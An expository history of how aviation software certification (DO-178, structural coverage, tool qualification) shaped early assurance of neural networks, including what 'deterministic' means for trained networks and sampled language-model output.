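# How engineers' expectation of deterministic software shaped early AI safety assurance

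## How safety-critical software was certified before machine learning

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill people or wreck the machine it runs in. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, times the braking of cars and guides missiles. Before a new type of airliner enters service, a public authority must formally accept that it meets the safety rules. Engineers call this certification, and they call the evidence and reasoning behind it assurance.

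The software rules developed between the early 1980s and 2011 were based on a particular kind of program. People wrote down what the program should do, programmers wrote instructions to do it, and a trained reader could check the instructions against the description. Given the same input, the program gave the same output. A neural network does not fit these expectations neatly because its behaviour comes from training on examples. Much of the later argument over certifying neural networks was about which of these expectations engineers could safely give up.

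### Code does not wear out

Engineers had a mature way of dealing with hardware failure long before computers took over flight functions. Corroded pumps, brackets cracked by fatigue and slightly defective batches of resistors are examples of random faults. Nobody can predict when a particular pump will fail, but a large population of pumps fails at a fairly steady rate, and engineers can combine the failure rates of the parts to estimate how often the whole system will fail.

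Software does not corrode or wear out, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, and its copies do not vary in manufacture. A program fails because of a mistake in its specification or design, which engineers call a systematic fault, and it fails again whenever the same circumstances recur. One of Daniels and Tudor's examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. Every other copy fails that day too, so a spare computer running the same code, the usual remedy for random faults, does not help.

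On this view, a program does not have a failure rate the way a pump does. DO-178C, the current aviation guidance on software, states that developing software to a particular level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", and that safety analysts may not treat levels as if they were hardware failure rates. Daniels and Tudor remark that mechanical engineers who still want a number for the software tend to be unhappy when told it is either one or zero.

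Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor were writing against, disagree. They accept that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail in them, but they argue that statistics still apply because nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, which makes the failures look random from outside. Standards bodies split on the question. In aviation the sceptics about failure rates won, so with no rate to measure, engineers worked to show that the software was correct, and worked harder where a failure would do more harm.

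### From the aircraft down to the code

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not the software on its own. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) explains that this is because many hazards come from unforeseen interactions between supposedly separate systems. The manufacturer's engineers start from the functions the aircraft needs, such as fuel management or flight control, and ask what would happen if each one stopped, worked incorrectly, or did something unintended. They grade the results, called failure conditions, as catastrophic (the aircraft could not continue safe flight and landing), hazardous, major, minor or no effect. The worse the condition, the rarer it has to be. A catastrophic one must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as not expected to happen during the operational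 life of all aircraft of the type.

The FAA allows engineers to read that phrase as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. Rushby gives two ways of arriving at the figure. The first starts from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

Suppose each aircraft has ten systems and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which makes 100 conditions in all. If the fleet is to get through its life without a catastrophe, the budget for each condition is about

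1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

At exactly that rate, each condition has roughly a one in a hundred chance of occurring during the life of the fleet, so the expected total across all hundred is about one catastrophe.

The second derivation starts from past accident rates. Aircraft of the generation before software took over had a serious accident about once in a million hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one in 10⁷ hours. Dividing that rate among the same 100 conditions again gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The aim is only to keep flying from becoming more dangerous than it was. Newer types are built in the thousands, fly more hours and stay in service longer than either calculation assumes, but regulators have kept the number as a customary aid to judgement. The matching figures for hazardous and major conditions are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵.

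All of these probabilities apply to events that happen to an aircraft. As engineers work down from the aircraft to its systems and subsystems, they reach components, including software, whose internal workings they no longer analyse for safety. They write requirements for these components instead, and the implementation must meet them.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C. The argument's conclusion is partly about safety, but its premises are entirely about correctness. This inference is generally bad, since a program can meet its requirements and still cause a crash if the requirements are wrong. Holloway and Graydon defend it for DO-178C because a separate safety process is supposed to put everything that safety demands into the requirements, and also reviews any requirement the software developers add. They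 observe that some critics of DO-178 seem unaware of this arrangement. It also means that developers can correctly implement a flawed system requirement without the software process catching the flaw.

### What developers must show under DO-178

RTCA, an American advisory committee whose recommendations guide the FAA, produces DO-178 jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12. They issued the first edition in 1982 and revision A in 1985. Revision B, issued in December 1992, was a complete rewrite with more software levels and with tables listing what each level required. It was the working standard for about two decades. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) dates revision C to 13 December 2011, and regulators recognised the revision in 2013.

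The committee that wrote revision C began meeting in March 2005, with instructions to stay compatible with revision B where possible. Brosgol and Comar (2010), in *DO-178C*, describe its choice as one between major and minor surgery. The committee chose minor surgery, correcting and clarifying the core text and covering newer techniques, such as formal methods (mathematical proofs about programs), in separate supplements. So when neural networks began to attract serious interest in aviation, the document in force was still largely the 1992 text.

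DO-178 is guidance, not law, and an applicant may propose another approach. But EASA, the European aviation regulator, sets out how it applies DO-178 in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, under which an applicant who uses DO-178 should satisfy every objective for the level assigned to the software. An objective is a result to demonstrate, such as the source code's compliance with the detailed requirements, and the developer largely chooses how to demonstrate it.

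The worst failure condition to which the software could contribute determines its assurance level, from A to E. The table shows the number of objectives at each level. The DO-178B figures come from Brosgol and Comar, whose totals match Rushby's. The DO-178C figures come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

| Level | Worst failure condition | DO-178B objectives | Of these, checked independently | DO-178C objectives |
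|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 25 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 14 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 2 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 2 | 26 |
| E | No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main difference between the top two software levels in DO-178B is how much verification must be independent, meaning done by someone other than the item's developer. Level A covers software whose failure could bring down an airliner, and level B covers software whose failure could seriously injure a few passengers. Level A adds only one objective, a test of coverage called MC/DC, but it requires independent checks for eleven more objectives than level B does. Designated Engineering Representatives, whom the FAA approves and the manufacturers employ, do much of the FAA's own oversight.

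Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its companion volume for the reasons each objective applies at some levels and not others, and mostly found none. When the revision committee tried to compile a full rationale, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why, and least of all about how to distribute them among the levels. Engineers later had to decide whether a trained network met the "intent" of objectives whose purpose the committee had never settled.

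Traceability connects the objectives. Developers break the system requirements assigned to software into high-level requirements, break those into low-level requirements, and write source code from the low-level ones. They record the links at every step, including links to the tests. Brosgol and Comar explain that tracing down from the requirements shows that no function is missing, while tracing up from the code shows that it contains nothing the requirements don't call for. Some requirements arise only during design and have no parent requirement. Developers send these "derived" requirements back to the safety engineers for review.

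Conventional certification assumes that someone can state the correct behaviour in advance. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, expresses this in logic. Let ψ describe the starting conditions and φ the requirement. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ is true and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ is true. An engineer who can write φ can also work out what counts as misbehaviour and write a test to detect it. Programmers of safety-critical systems also follow conservative coding rules that limit non-determinism and cap memory use, for example by banning recursion (a routine that calls itself) and the allocation of new memory while the program runs.

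Configuration control ties the evidence to a particular program. DO-178B has six objectives for it, all of which apply at every level from D to A. Developers label each version of each item, review changes, log problems, archive releases and control which version goes aboard which aircraft. They also record which programming tools they used, because different versions of a compiler, which turns source code into executable code, may produce slightly different results from the same source.

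Developers do not usually assume the compiler is correct, which is one reason they test the executable code as well as review the source. DO-178B separates development tools, which could insert an error into the software, from verification tools, which could only fail to detect one. It takes a great deal of work to get a development tool "qualified", or accepted as trustworthy, because developers can then skip other checks that would have caught its mistakes.

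### Coverage and the decision to stop testing

Nobody can test a flight program on every possible input, so testers need another way to decide when they have tested enough. Under DO-178, they write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes coverage as an exit criterion, which defines how much testing is enough. It attributes the reliance on coverage partly to the lack of anything better, since the statistical quality control that works for physical devices does not carry over to software.

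The coverage requirement gets stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take the decision "(A and B) or C". It might govern a warning horn that sounds when the landing gear is up (A) and the aircraft is low (B), or when a mechanic presses a test button (C). Three conditions, each true or false, give 2³ = 8 combinations. Four of them are enough for MC/DC:

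| Test | A | B | C | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | sounds |
| FTF | false | true | false | silent |
| TFF | true | false | false | silent |
| TFT | true | false | true | sounds |

The first two tests, TTF and FTF, differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome by itself. In the same way, TTF and TFF show that B does, and TFF and TFT show that C does. The weaker criteria would have missed more errors. For example, TTF and FTF alone produce both outcomes of the decision, which satisfies level B, but code that mistakenly contained just "A" would pass both tests. TFF exposes that mistake.

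The four tests can still miss an error. If the programmer had written "exclusive or" instead of "or", all four would pass, and only the untested combination, TTT, would reveal that the horn goes silent when somebody presses the button during a real alarm.

Engineers accept the gaps because exhaustive testing takes too long. A decision with *n* inputs needs 2ⁿ tests to cover every combination, while MC/DC needs, in general, a minimum of *n* + 1. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, testing every combination of 36 inputs at a hundred tests a second would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC would need a minimum of 37 tests. Decisions that large are rare, but two of some 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five level A units from mid-1990s airliners had 36 or more conditions. About four-fifths had only one. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst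 and Veerhusen, cites an industry survey in which many developers found even MC/DC difficult to meet and exorbitantly expensive.

Rushby distinguishes three purposes that modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) can serve. The first is to test the executable code thoroughly. The second is to force engineers to write detailed requirements. The tests are derived from the requirements but must reach every branch of the code, so the requirements need essentially the same branching structure as the code. The third is to expose unreachable code, which shows up as code that no requirement-based test can exercise. Such code may turn out to be reachable in a situation the requirements don't cover. A substitute for MC/DC that tests the code just as thoroughly would serve the first purpose but might not serve the other two.

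### Standards outside civil aviation

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for programmable safety systems in industry, from chemical plants to machinery. Engineers using it assign a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level corresponds to a range of failure rates. For a system in continuous operation, SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Unlike DO-178C, IEC 61508 includes statistical testing among its recommended techniques for software.

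ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts that scheme to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) depend on how severe the possible harm is, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and how well the driver could still control it. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, no official table converts an aviation level into an automotive one, although engineers in both industries use requirements-based tests, traceability and structural coverage.

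MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, applies to whole weapon systems. Engineers using it rank an ordinary hazard by severity and probability. For software, they replace probability with the degree of control the software has over the hazard. Severity and degree of control together determine how rigorous the development must be.

The British Ministry of Defence issued Def Stan 00-55, its standard for safety-related software, in interim form in 1991. It relied more on mathematics than the other standards did, and expected formal specification and proof for the most critical code. The ministry later came to rely more on Def Stan 00-56, under which the developer presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use.

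### Rushby's puzzle

Regulators state how often a failure condition may occur, but the software objectives attached to that condition are all about correctness. At the higher levels, developers meet more of these objectives. Rushby describes this as a conundrum, because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should imply a lower rate of failure.

The tolerable rate for a catastrophic condition is 10⁻⁹ per hour, a hundred times lower than the 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one. For the more severe condition, DO-178B adds one objective and eleven independent checks for software developers, but no calculation links these additions to the lower rate.

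People in the field disagreed about how much confidence a development process could justify in the finished software. Gérard Ladier of Airbus, quoted by Brosgol and Comar, argued that confidence has to come from how software is made because nobody can count the errors left in it: "You can’t deliver clean water in a dirty pipe". Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, told the revision committee in 2005 that the link between a development process and the properties of its product was too weak to justify any confidence, and asked for mathematical argument about the delivered system. Rushby summarized the situation at a 2006 workshop by saying that engineers who cannot demonstrate how well they have done will "show how hard we’ve tried".

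Ladier's position explains why a bad process is a warning sign, but not why a good one should make a hundredfold difference. Rushby later proposed an answer based on the probability that a program contains no dangerous faults, but he also noted that the question had received little attention. When he wrote, no passenger crash had been blamed on software error, so practitioners had little reason to pursue the question.

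### The assumptions behind the method

Engineers who worked under these rules relied on eight assumptions. Some are explicit in DO-178. Others were nearly true of ordinary code, so engineers rarely had to defend them.

1. The same input in the same environment gives the same output. This is repeatability, the narrow sense of "deterministic", and without it a passed test is a poor guide to the next run.

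2. Somebody can specify the behaviour beforehand, precisely enough for a tester to tell a right output from a wrong one.

3. People can read the code, and can trace every part of it up to a requirement and every requirement down to code and tests.

4. Coverage of the code's structure tells testers when they may stop.

5. Software has no failure rate. Developers argue that it is correct, and safety engineers do their sums about probability elsewhere in the aircraft.

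6. The evidence concerns one fixed version. After a change to the code, or to the compiler that built it, developers have to establish which of the old evidence still holds.

7. Engineers can either trust their tools or check what the tools produce. DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools to qualify for trust.

8. The program behaves in service as it behaved in test. Developers run tests on the same type of computer that will fly, and nothing the program encounters in the air rewrites its instructions.

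## What engineers meant by "deterministic", and whether a trained network qualifies

A common objection to neural networks in aircraft is that they are not deterministic. Aviation engineers were arguing over that word before they had to certify any networks, because DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified, whether they generated code or tested it. DO-178B defined deterministic tools as those that produce "the same output for the same input data" when they run in the same environment.

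### The tool rule

*Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems* (Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues, 2007) reports on an FAA-sponsored study of how developers coped with the rule. The study's 2002 surveys drew only 42 responses, mostly from makers of avionics and engine controls, so the evidence is thin. Industry representatives did not know how to show that a tool was deterministic, and the researchers judged the requirement "not realistically testable".

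Much of the difficulty came from the word "environment". A code generator runs on an office workstation, where it gets memory from the operating system and shares the machine with other programs. To prove that the environment is the same on every run, the developer would also have to vouch for the behavior of Windows or Unix.

Vendors still argued that their tools were deterministic. One explained that its tool sorted the blocks of a design by name before generating code, so how the user had drawn them made no difference. As evidence, it cited more than 6,000 past designs, which it said had tested the tool "only implicitly". Another pointed out that the definition of "deterministic" covers only outputs, and concluded that it could rerun old tests and compare the results without proving anything about the tool's internals. Neither argument rules out a different result on the next run, but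 it is hard to see what evidence would.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order to its own certification staff, called the usual reading of "deterministic" "often too restrictive". Under the order, a tool could produce different outputs from the same input and still count as deterministic, as long as someone could establish that every possible output was correct.

The order's example is a design tool in which engineers draw diagrams. The tool stores each diagram as a table, and the sequence of the rows, which the user cannot control, affects the output. Two runs may therefore produce different files, but engineers can still establish that both are correct. The FAA did not allow this variation in tools that affect the final executable, the code that runs on the aircraft. Those tools still had to give exactly the same output for the same input.

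Kornecki and colleagues were not persuaded, and they kept the strict definition for their own research. They asked what counts as the output of a code generator. Two different texts generated from one diagram are two outputs if the output is the source code, but they may be only one if the output is the code's behaviour. They also objected that a process giving two results for one input is not a mathematical function.

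They also described the purest form of determinism as a bijection, in which each input has exactly one output and each output comes from exactly one input. Determinism doesn't require the second condition. A program that rounds numbers to the nearest ten turns both 41 and 42 into 40, and it is perfectly repeatable. They suggested replacing "deterministic" with "predictable", as some in the industry had begun to do, because predictability might be measurable, but they did not propose a measure.

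*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) describes the replacement for DO-178B's rules for tools, a separate document issued alongside DO-178C that grades tools on five levels. The FAA removed its reinterpretation of the DO-178B rules in the 2018 revision of its *Software Approval Guidelines*, which deleted twelve chapters because newer guidance covered their topics or the agency had dropped those topics.

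### Finishing on time

Engineers who build control systems also call a program "deterministic" if its instructions always finish within a known time. A flight computer may have to read its sensors and move a control surface many times a second, and a correct command that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. The tool makers did not need this guarantee. One respondent told Kornecki and colleagues that a tool could take a few minutes or an hour to generate the same source code, as long as the code was right.

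Timing became harder to guarantee when aircraft makers adopted multi-core processors, which run several programs at once on separate cores. The cores share memory and internal connections, so one program may have to wait while another uses them. Timing is complicated even without this interference. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* explains that modern processors use so many techniques to gain speed that the time an instruction takes depends on what ran before it.

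The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines determinism as the ability to produce a predictable outcome "in a specific period of time with repeatability". EASA's *Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) has the same wording, which both regulators took from DO-297, the guidance on computers shared by several aircraft systems. According to Rapita Systems, regulators chose this definition because nobody could show that a multi-core system was deterministic in DO-178C's sense.

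Regulators set conditions for using the new chips. At the higher assurance levels, developers have to find the ways in which programs on different cores can interfere with each other, and verify that they have dealt with each one. The FAA also left simultaneous multithreading outside its guidance because neither industry nor the authorities knew enough about it. This is a useful precedent for neural networks, because regulators changed the old definition of "deterministic" when worthwhile hardware failed it, and asked developers to keep the variation within limits.

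Many networks have more predictable running times than ordinary code. A typical image classifier does the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so it has no rarely used branch that might take much longer. A language model, however, takes longer to write a longer answer, and nobody knows the length beforehand, though a developer can set a maximum.

### Repeating, predicting and checking

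Timing aside, people arguing over tools confused repeatability with predictability and checkability. A program is predictable if an engineer can say beforehand what it will do, even on untested inputs. Its output is checkable if someone can tell whether it is right. The FAA's diagram tool was not strictly repeatable, but its output was checkable. Learned components tend to have different combinations of these three properties.

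| System | Repeatable? | Predictable? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen image classifier | Yes, if the arithmetic always runs in the same order | Not on new images | Usually by a person, rarely by a written rule |
| Network that learns online | Only if someone replays everything it has learned from | No, and less so as it changes | As above, but the answers may change after the check |
| Language model that samples | Only with the same random numbers and the same order of arithmetic | No | Depends on the task |

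A classifier that reports from camera images whether a runway is clear can be frozen after training, so that its weights, the numbers set by training, no longer change. It then runs a fixed calculation, so the same image gives the same answer. But an engineer who reads through its several million weights still cannot predict its answer for a runway that was not in its training images. A person can look at a photograph and judge whether the answer was right, but nobody has a complete written rule for "clear runway" that a test program could apply to every image. The classifier therefore meets the reading of "deterministic" that the FAA called too restrictive, but does not clearly meet the more lenient one.

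With online learning, a network's weights keep changing in service, so the same image may produce a different output next week. The network is still repeatable if the weights count as part of the input, and ordinary flight software also stores earlier readings. But the programmer of an ordinary control loop decides what it may store and how the stored data affect its output. In a network that learns without restriction, new data can change the response to almost any input. Two aircraft that leave the factory with identical software may soon be running different versions, neither of which the developer tested.

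A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step called sampling picks one at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. The random numbers normally come from a program that repeats the same series if it starts from the same seed, so even sampling is repeatable in principle. Testers can check some outputs, by running code the model has written or putting a mathematical argument through a proof checker, but there may be no comparable test for a paragraph of advice to a pilot.

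*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper comparing aviation rules with AI governance, shows how easily these properties are still confused. It says that a trained network does not satisfy the assumption that the same input gives the same output, because the network's behaviour does not follow directly from its written requirements. That may be a serious problem for certification, but it does not affect whether the network gives the same output each time. The paper adds, more convincingly, that a fixed language model that samples can give different answers to identical inputs.

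### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation arises in training. The weights usually start as random numbers, and the training program shuffles the examples. A different seed or order produces a different network from the same data. The two networks may score equally well in tests and still disagree on particular images.

This makes the training program an awkward case under the FAA's 2003 order. Its output goes into the aircraft, so the strict reading would apply, and a developer who wanted to qualify the program would have to fix the random seeds, the order of the data and the arithmetic. The alternative was to leave the program unqualified and check its output. Developers did this with compilers, but they could compare the compiled program with readable source code, which a file of weights doesn't have.

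Arithmetic is another source of variation. Computers usually store fractions in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. This means that the order of a sum can change the result. In the common 64-bit format:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The order in which a computer adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can change the total. If it starts with 0.1 + 0.2, it gets 0.30000000000000004, because it cannot store either number exactly, and the error carries over into the final sum. If it starts with 0.2 + 0.3, it gets 0.5, because the errors happen to disappear in the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives a more extreme example, in which adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

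A network adds up very long lists of numbers, and because of rounding, the totals can differ slightly when the order of addition changes. These differences are usually too small to matter. But when two candidates for a language model's next token are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one comes first. Since the model bases each token on all the earlier ones, the rest of the answer may then change too.

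Thinking Machines measured how often this happens by giving the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

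Thinking Machines found that the variation came from changes in how many requests the server was handling at once. A server groups requests from several users into a batch, and the batch size changes with traffic. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so it adds the same numbers in a different order. Many engineers had blamed the graphics processors that run these models, which do thousands of calculations in parallel that may finish in any order. That does affect some calculations, including a common step in training, but running a trained model normally involves no sums whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

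The researchers fixed this by rewriting the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first repeatable version and 42 seconds on an improved one.

This is the same problem the tool makers had with "environment". The system is deterministic for whoever runs the server, because the same set of requests produces the same outputs, but not for a single user, because other people's requests are part of the environment and the user can neither see nor control them. An aircraft maker has more control, because a flight computer that processes one camera image at a time always has a batch of one, and the developer decides what else runs on it.

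*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) cites two new systems for making output repeatable. LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, uses what its developers call verified speculation, and CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, pads the work with dummy entries. But according to Google documentation that the paper also cites, models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward ignore the temperature setting and two settings that limit the choice of tokens. Developers who build on those models can no longer use these settings to request the most probable token every time.

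### Small changes to the input

None of these repairs makes a network predictable. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Such altered pictures became known as adversarial examples. In the best-known case, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published the following year, a network labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. When they added a pattern too faint to see, the network labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The network was repeatable, so it would have given the altered picture the same wrong label every time.

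Goodfellow and his co-authors explained this with simple arithmetic. Suppose one unit in a network adds up 10,000 pixel values after multiplying each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. Someone who knows the weights can raise every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every other pixel by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the sum, but all of them push in the same direction:

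10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

If the same small changes were random, most of them would cancel out, and the sum would typically move by about 0.01, a hundred times less. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor way to find adversarial examples. A network may work correctly despite ordinary camera noise and still fail on a pattern that someone has calculated to cause an error.

Conventional programs can also change their output after a tiny change in input. A warning horn that sounds below 500 feet is silent at 501. But the engineers put that threshold in the requirements, and testers know to try both sides of it. In a trained network the thresholds come from training, and nobody has a list of them.

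Researchers have since trained networks to resist such attacks, with partial success. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best network classified about 74% of the images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at around 90%, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object. These figures measure resistance to a deliberate attacker, whereas an aircraft camera will mostly be affected by rain, glare and dirt. But they show that a network's success on one image is weak evidence that it will succeed on another that looks almost the same.

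### Is AI "fundamentally non-deterministic"?

EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which describes the working group drafting Europe's aviation standard for machine learning, says AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Engineers who want to certify frozen networks, some of whom have built projects on the idea, reply that such a network is a fixed function and therefore as deterministic as any other program.

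The engineers are right about repeatability. The Thinking Machines experiment supports them even in the hard case of a very large language model on a shared server, where the variation disappeared once the sums ran in a fixed order. The contrast with "other avionics software" is also overstated, because regulators had already accepted multi-core processors that did not meet the older definition.

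EUROCAE's description makes more sense if it refers to the link between what engineers ask for and what they get. According to CoDANN II, a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, this link is "statistical rather than deterministic" in machine learning. A developer can ask for a classifier that recognises runways, and training will produce one that does so in some proportion of cases. Freezing the weights does not change that proportion or show which cases the network will get wrong.

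Repeatability is still useful because it lets investigators reproduce a failure and lets testers be sure that a changed result comes from a changed program, but it does not make the program correct. Kornecki and colleagues quote the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, which defines deterministic code by the property that "if it fails, it will always fail". A frozen network that mistakes a grey fuel truck for empty tarmac meets that definition, because it will make the same mistake whenever it is given the same input.

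## How assessors first dealt with neural networks, 1988 to 2010

Most of the AI that assessors met in the 1980s consisted of knowledge-based systems, also called expert systems, which applied rules written by people and could not learn. Their advocates presented them as a break with ordinary software, which caused problems for the engineers who wanted to use them in flight.

### Expert systems

In *Application of Flight Systems Methodologies to the Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Duke (1988) proposed testing expert systems the way NASA's Dryden flight research facility in California tested any other flight control software, with design reviews, simulation, version control and a final safety panel. The expert systems of the day could not learn, had "few nondeterministic properties" and, however complex, were "not unpredictable". Duke expected the panel to reject any system whose developers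 kept talking about what AI might one day do, and thought the advocates' own "mystification and obfuscation" was perhaps the biggest obstacle to approval.

Duke's trial case was an autopilot that held an F-15 fighter within 50 feet of a chosen altitude. It had ten rules, one of which moved the stick forward if the aircraft was accelerating upwards too fast. Ordinary control equations could easily do the job, so engineers already knew what correct behaviour looked like. The first version worked very well from some starting conditions and badly from many others. The engineers could write down what the autopilot could and could not do only after several rounds of changes, and that description became the basis of its specification. This weakened the assumption that engineers specify a system's behaviour beforehand, although Duke thought this happened with any new control technique.

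The old method also ran into trouble over testing. Engineers had no good tools for examining the rules separately, so they had to test the program as a whole. At each combination of speed and altitude, the autopilot needed at least eight tests. A full autopilot controls three axes of movement, and Duke wanted to test every combination:

8 × 8 × 8 = 512

Each flight condition requires 512 tests, not counting those that simulate failures. Duke hoped that automated testing would help, and admitted that conventional software had much the same problem.

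In 1993, Harrison, Saunders and Saraceni wrote that "AI-based systems with learning capability are unlikely to appear in civil aircraft". Their conference paper, *Artificial intelligence and expert systems for avionics*, was based on a technical report for the FAA's research centre. According to Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, who quote it in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, the paper was much more hopeful about deterministic expert systems, which it said could meet the objectives of DO-178B, then only months old.

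The forecast still held in 2024, when *ML meets aerospace*, by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. That claim depends on what counts as AI, since Schweiger and colleagues class the Airbus A320's system displays, which change to suit the situation, as a rule-based expert system. On either definition, commercial aircraft still had no components that learn.

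### Networks as statistics

Nobody writes the rules in a neural network, so assessors could not apply Duke's argument unchanged. In the late 1990s, Aston University in Birmingham and Lloyd's Register, a British safety assessment company, developed guidelines for assessing networks. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues treated a network as a statistical model, similar to a straight line fitted through a scatter of points but more flexible.

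Nabney and colleagues compared training a neural network to compiling. The software that trains and runs the network is like a compiler, and the finished weights are like machine code, which people do not expect to read either. This software is short and conventional, so assessors can check it by the usual methods. Data takes the place of source code, and they concluded that it had become part of the program. They wanted developers to keep the data under the same control as other project documents, and to record the random seeds so that someone else could repeat the training.

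This approach kept repeatability and version control but gave up the idea that software is either correct or not. Since people could not interpret the weights, assessors had to estimate how often the network would be wrong. Nabney and colleagues thought this might even be an advantage, because safety cases usually set a limit on the probability of failure. That suited the industrial plants that Lloyd's Register dealt with better than it suited aviation, where software was not assigned a failure rate.

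Assessors also tried to identify when a network's answers were unreliable. A network tends to be reliable where it had many training examples and unreliable where it had few, so they recommended a monitor that would warn when an input was unlike the training examples. A related technique, error bars, gives a range of likely values around each answer.

Two British projects served as test cases. One was Questar, a medical product that classified brain recordings from sleeping patients. It analysed a night's sleep in ten seconds, compared with about an hour by hand. Its developers had tested it thoroughly, on 7,200 samples and in clinical use, but they had set its performance targets only at the end of the project. Its error bars proved unreliable on new data. Questar also had no check for unfamiliar recordings, which it tended to label as wakefulness. The other project, still at an early stage,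 was a neural network to replace the lookup tables that control an engine's ignition timing and fuel injection. Its developers had assumed, without checking, that the random errors in their measurements followed a particular pattern.

Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to check a well-run network project about as effectively as conventional software. Their evidence is modest, since one of the two systems only advised clinicians and the other was not finished. Questar makes a stronger case for the monitor, because without it users could not have told an unfamiliar recording from a wakeful patient.

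In the NASA-funded report *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, Broderick (1997) tried to fit AI into the traditional software development process and outlined a way to check a neural flight controller. NASA was soon working on a much fuller approach.

### NASA's guide of 2002

NASA became interested in neural networks because of aircraft accidents. Over thirty years, at least ten aircraft had suffered major flight control failures, killing more than 1,100 people. NASA hoped a neural network could learn how a damaged aircraft was responding and help the pilot control it with whatever still worked. Its Intelligent Flight Control System was an experiment to try this on a modified F-15.

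*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) was the project's guide to checking such networks. It distinguishes pre-trained networks, which are frozen before flight, from online-learning networks. The F-15 design used both. A pre-trained network held the aircraft's normal aerodynamic characteristics, and an online network learned corrections when the sensors showed that the real aircraft was behaving differently. The guide covers mainly pre-trained networks. It describes one type of online network but leaves a full treatment to research that NASA had under way.

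Because the weights were fixed, most of the old method still applied. Engineers could choose an input, work out the expected output and compare it with the network's output. They also had to check that loading the weights onto a computer did not alter them, because NASA was reusing a network from earlier work.

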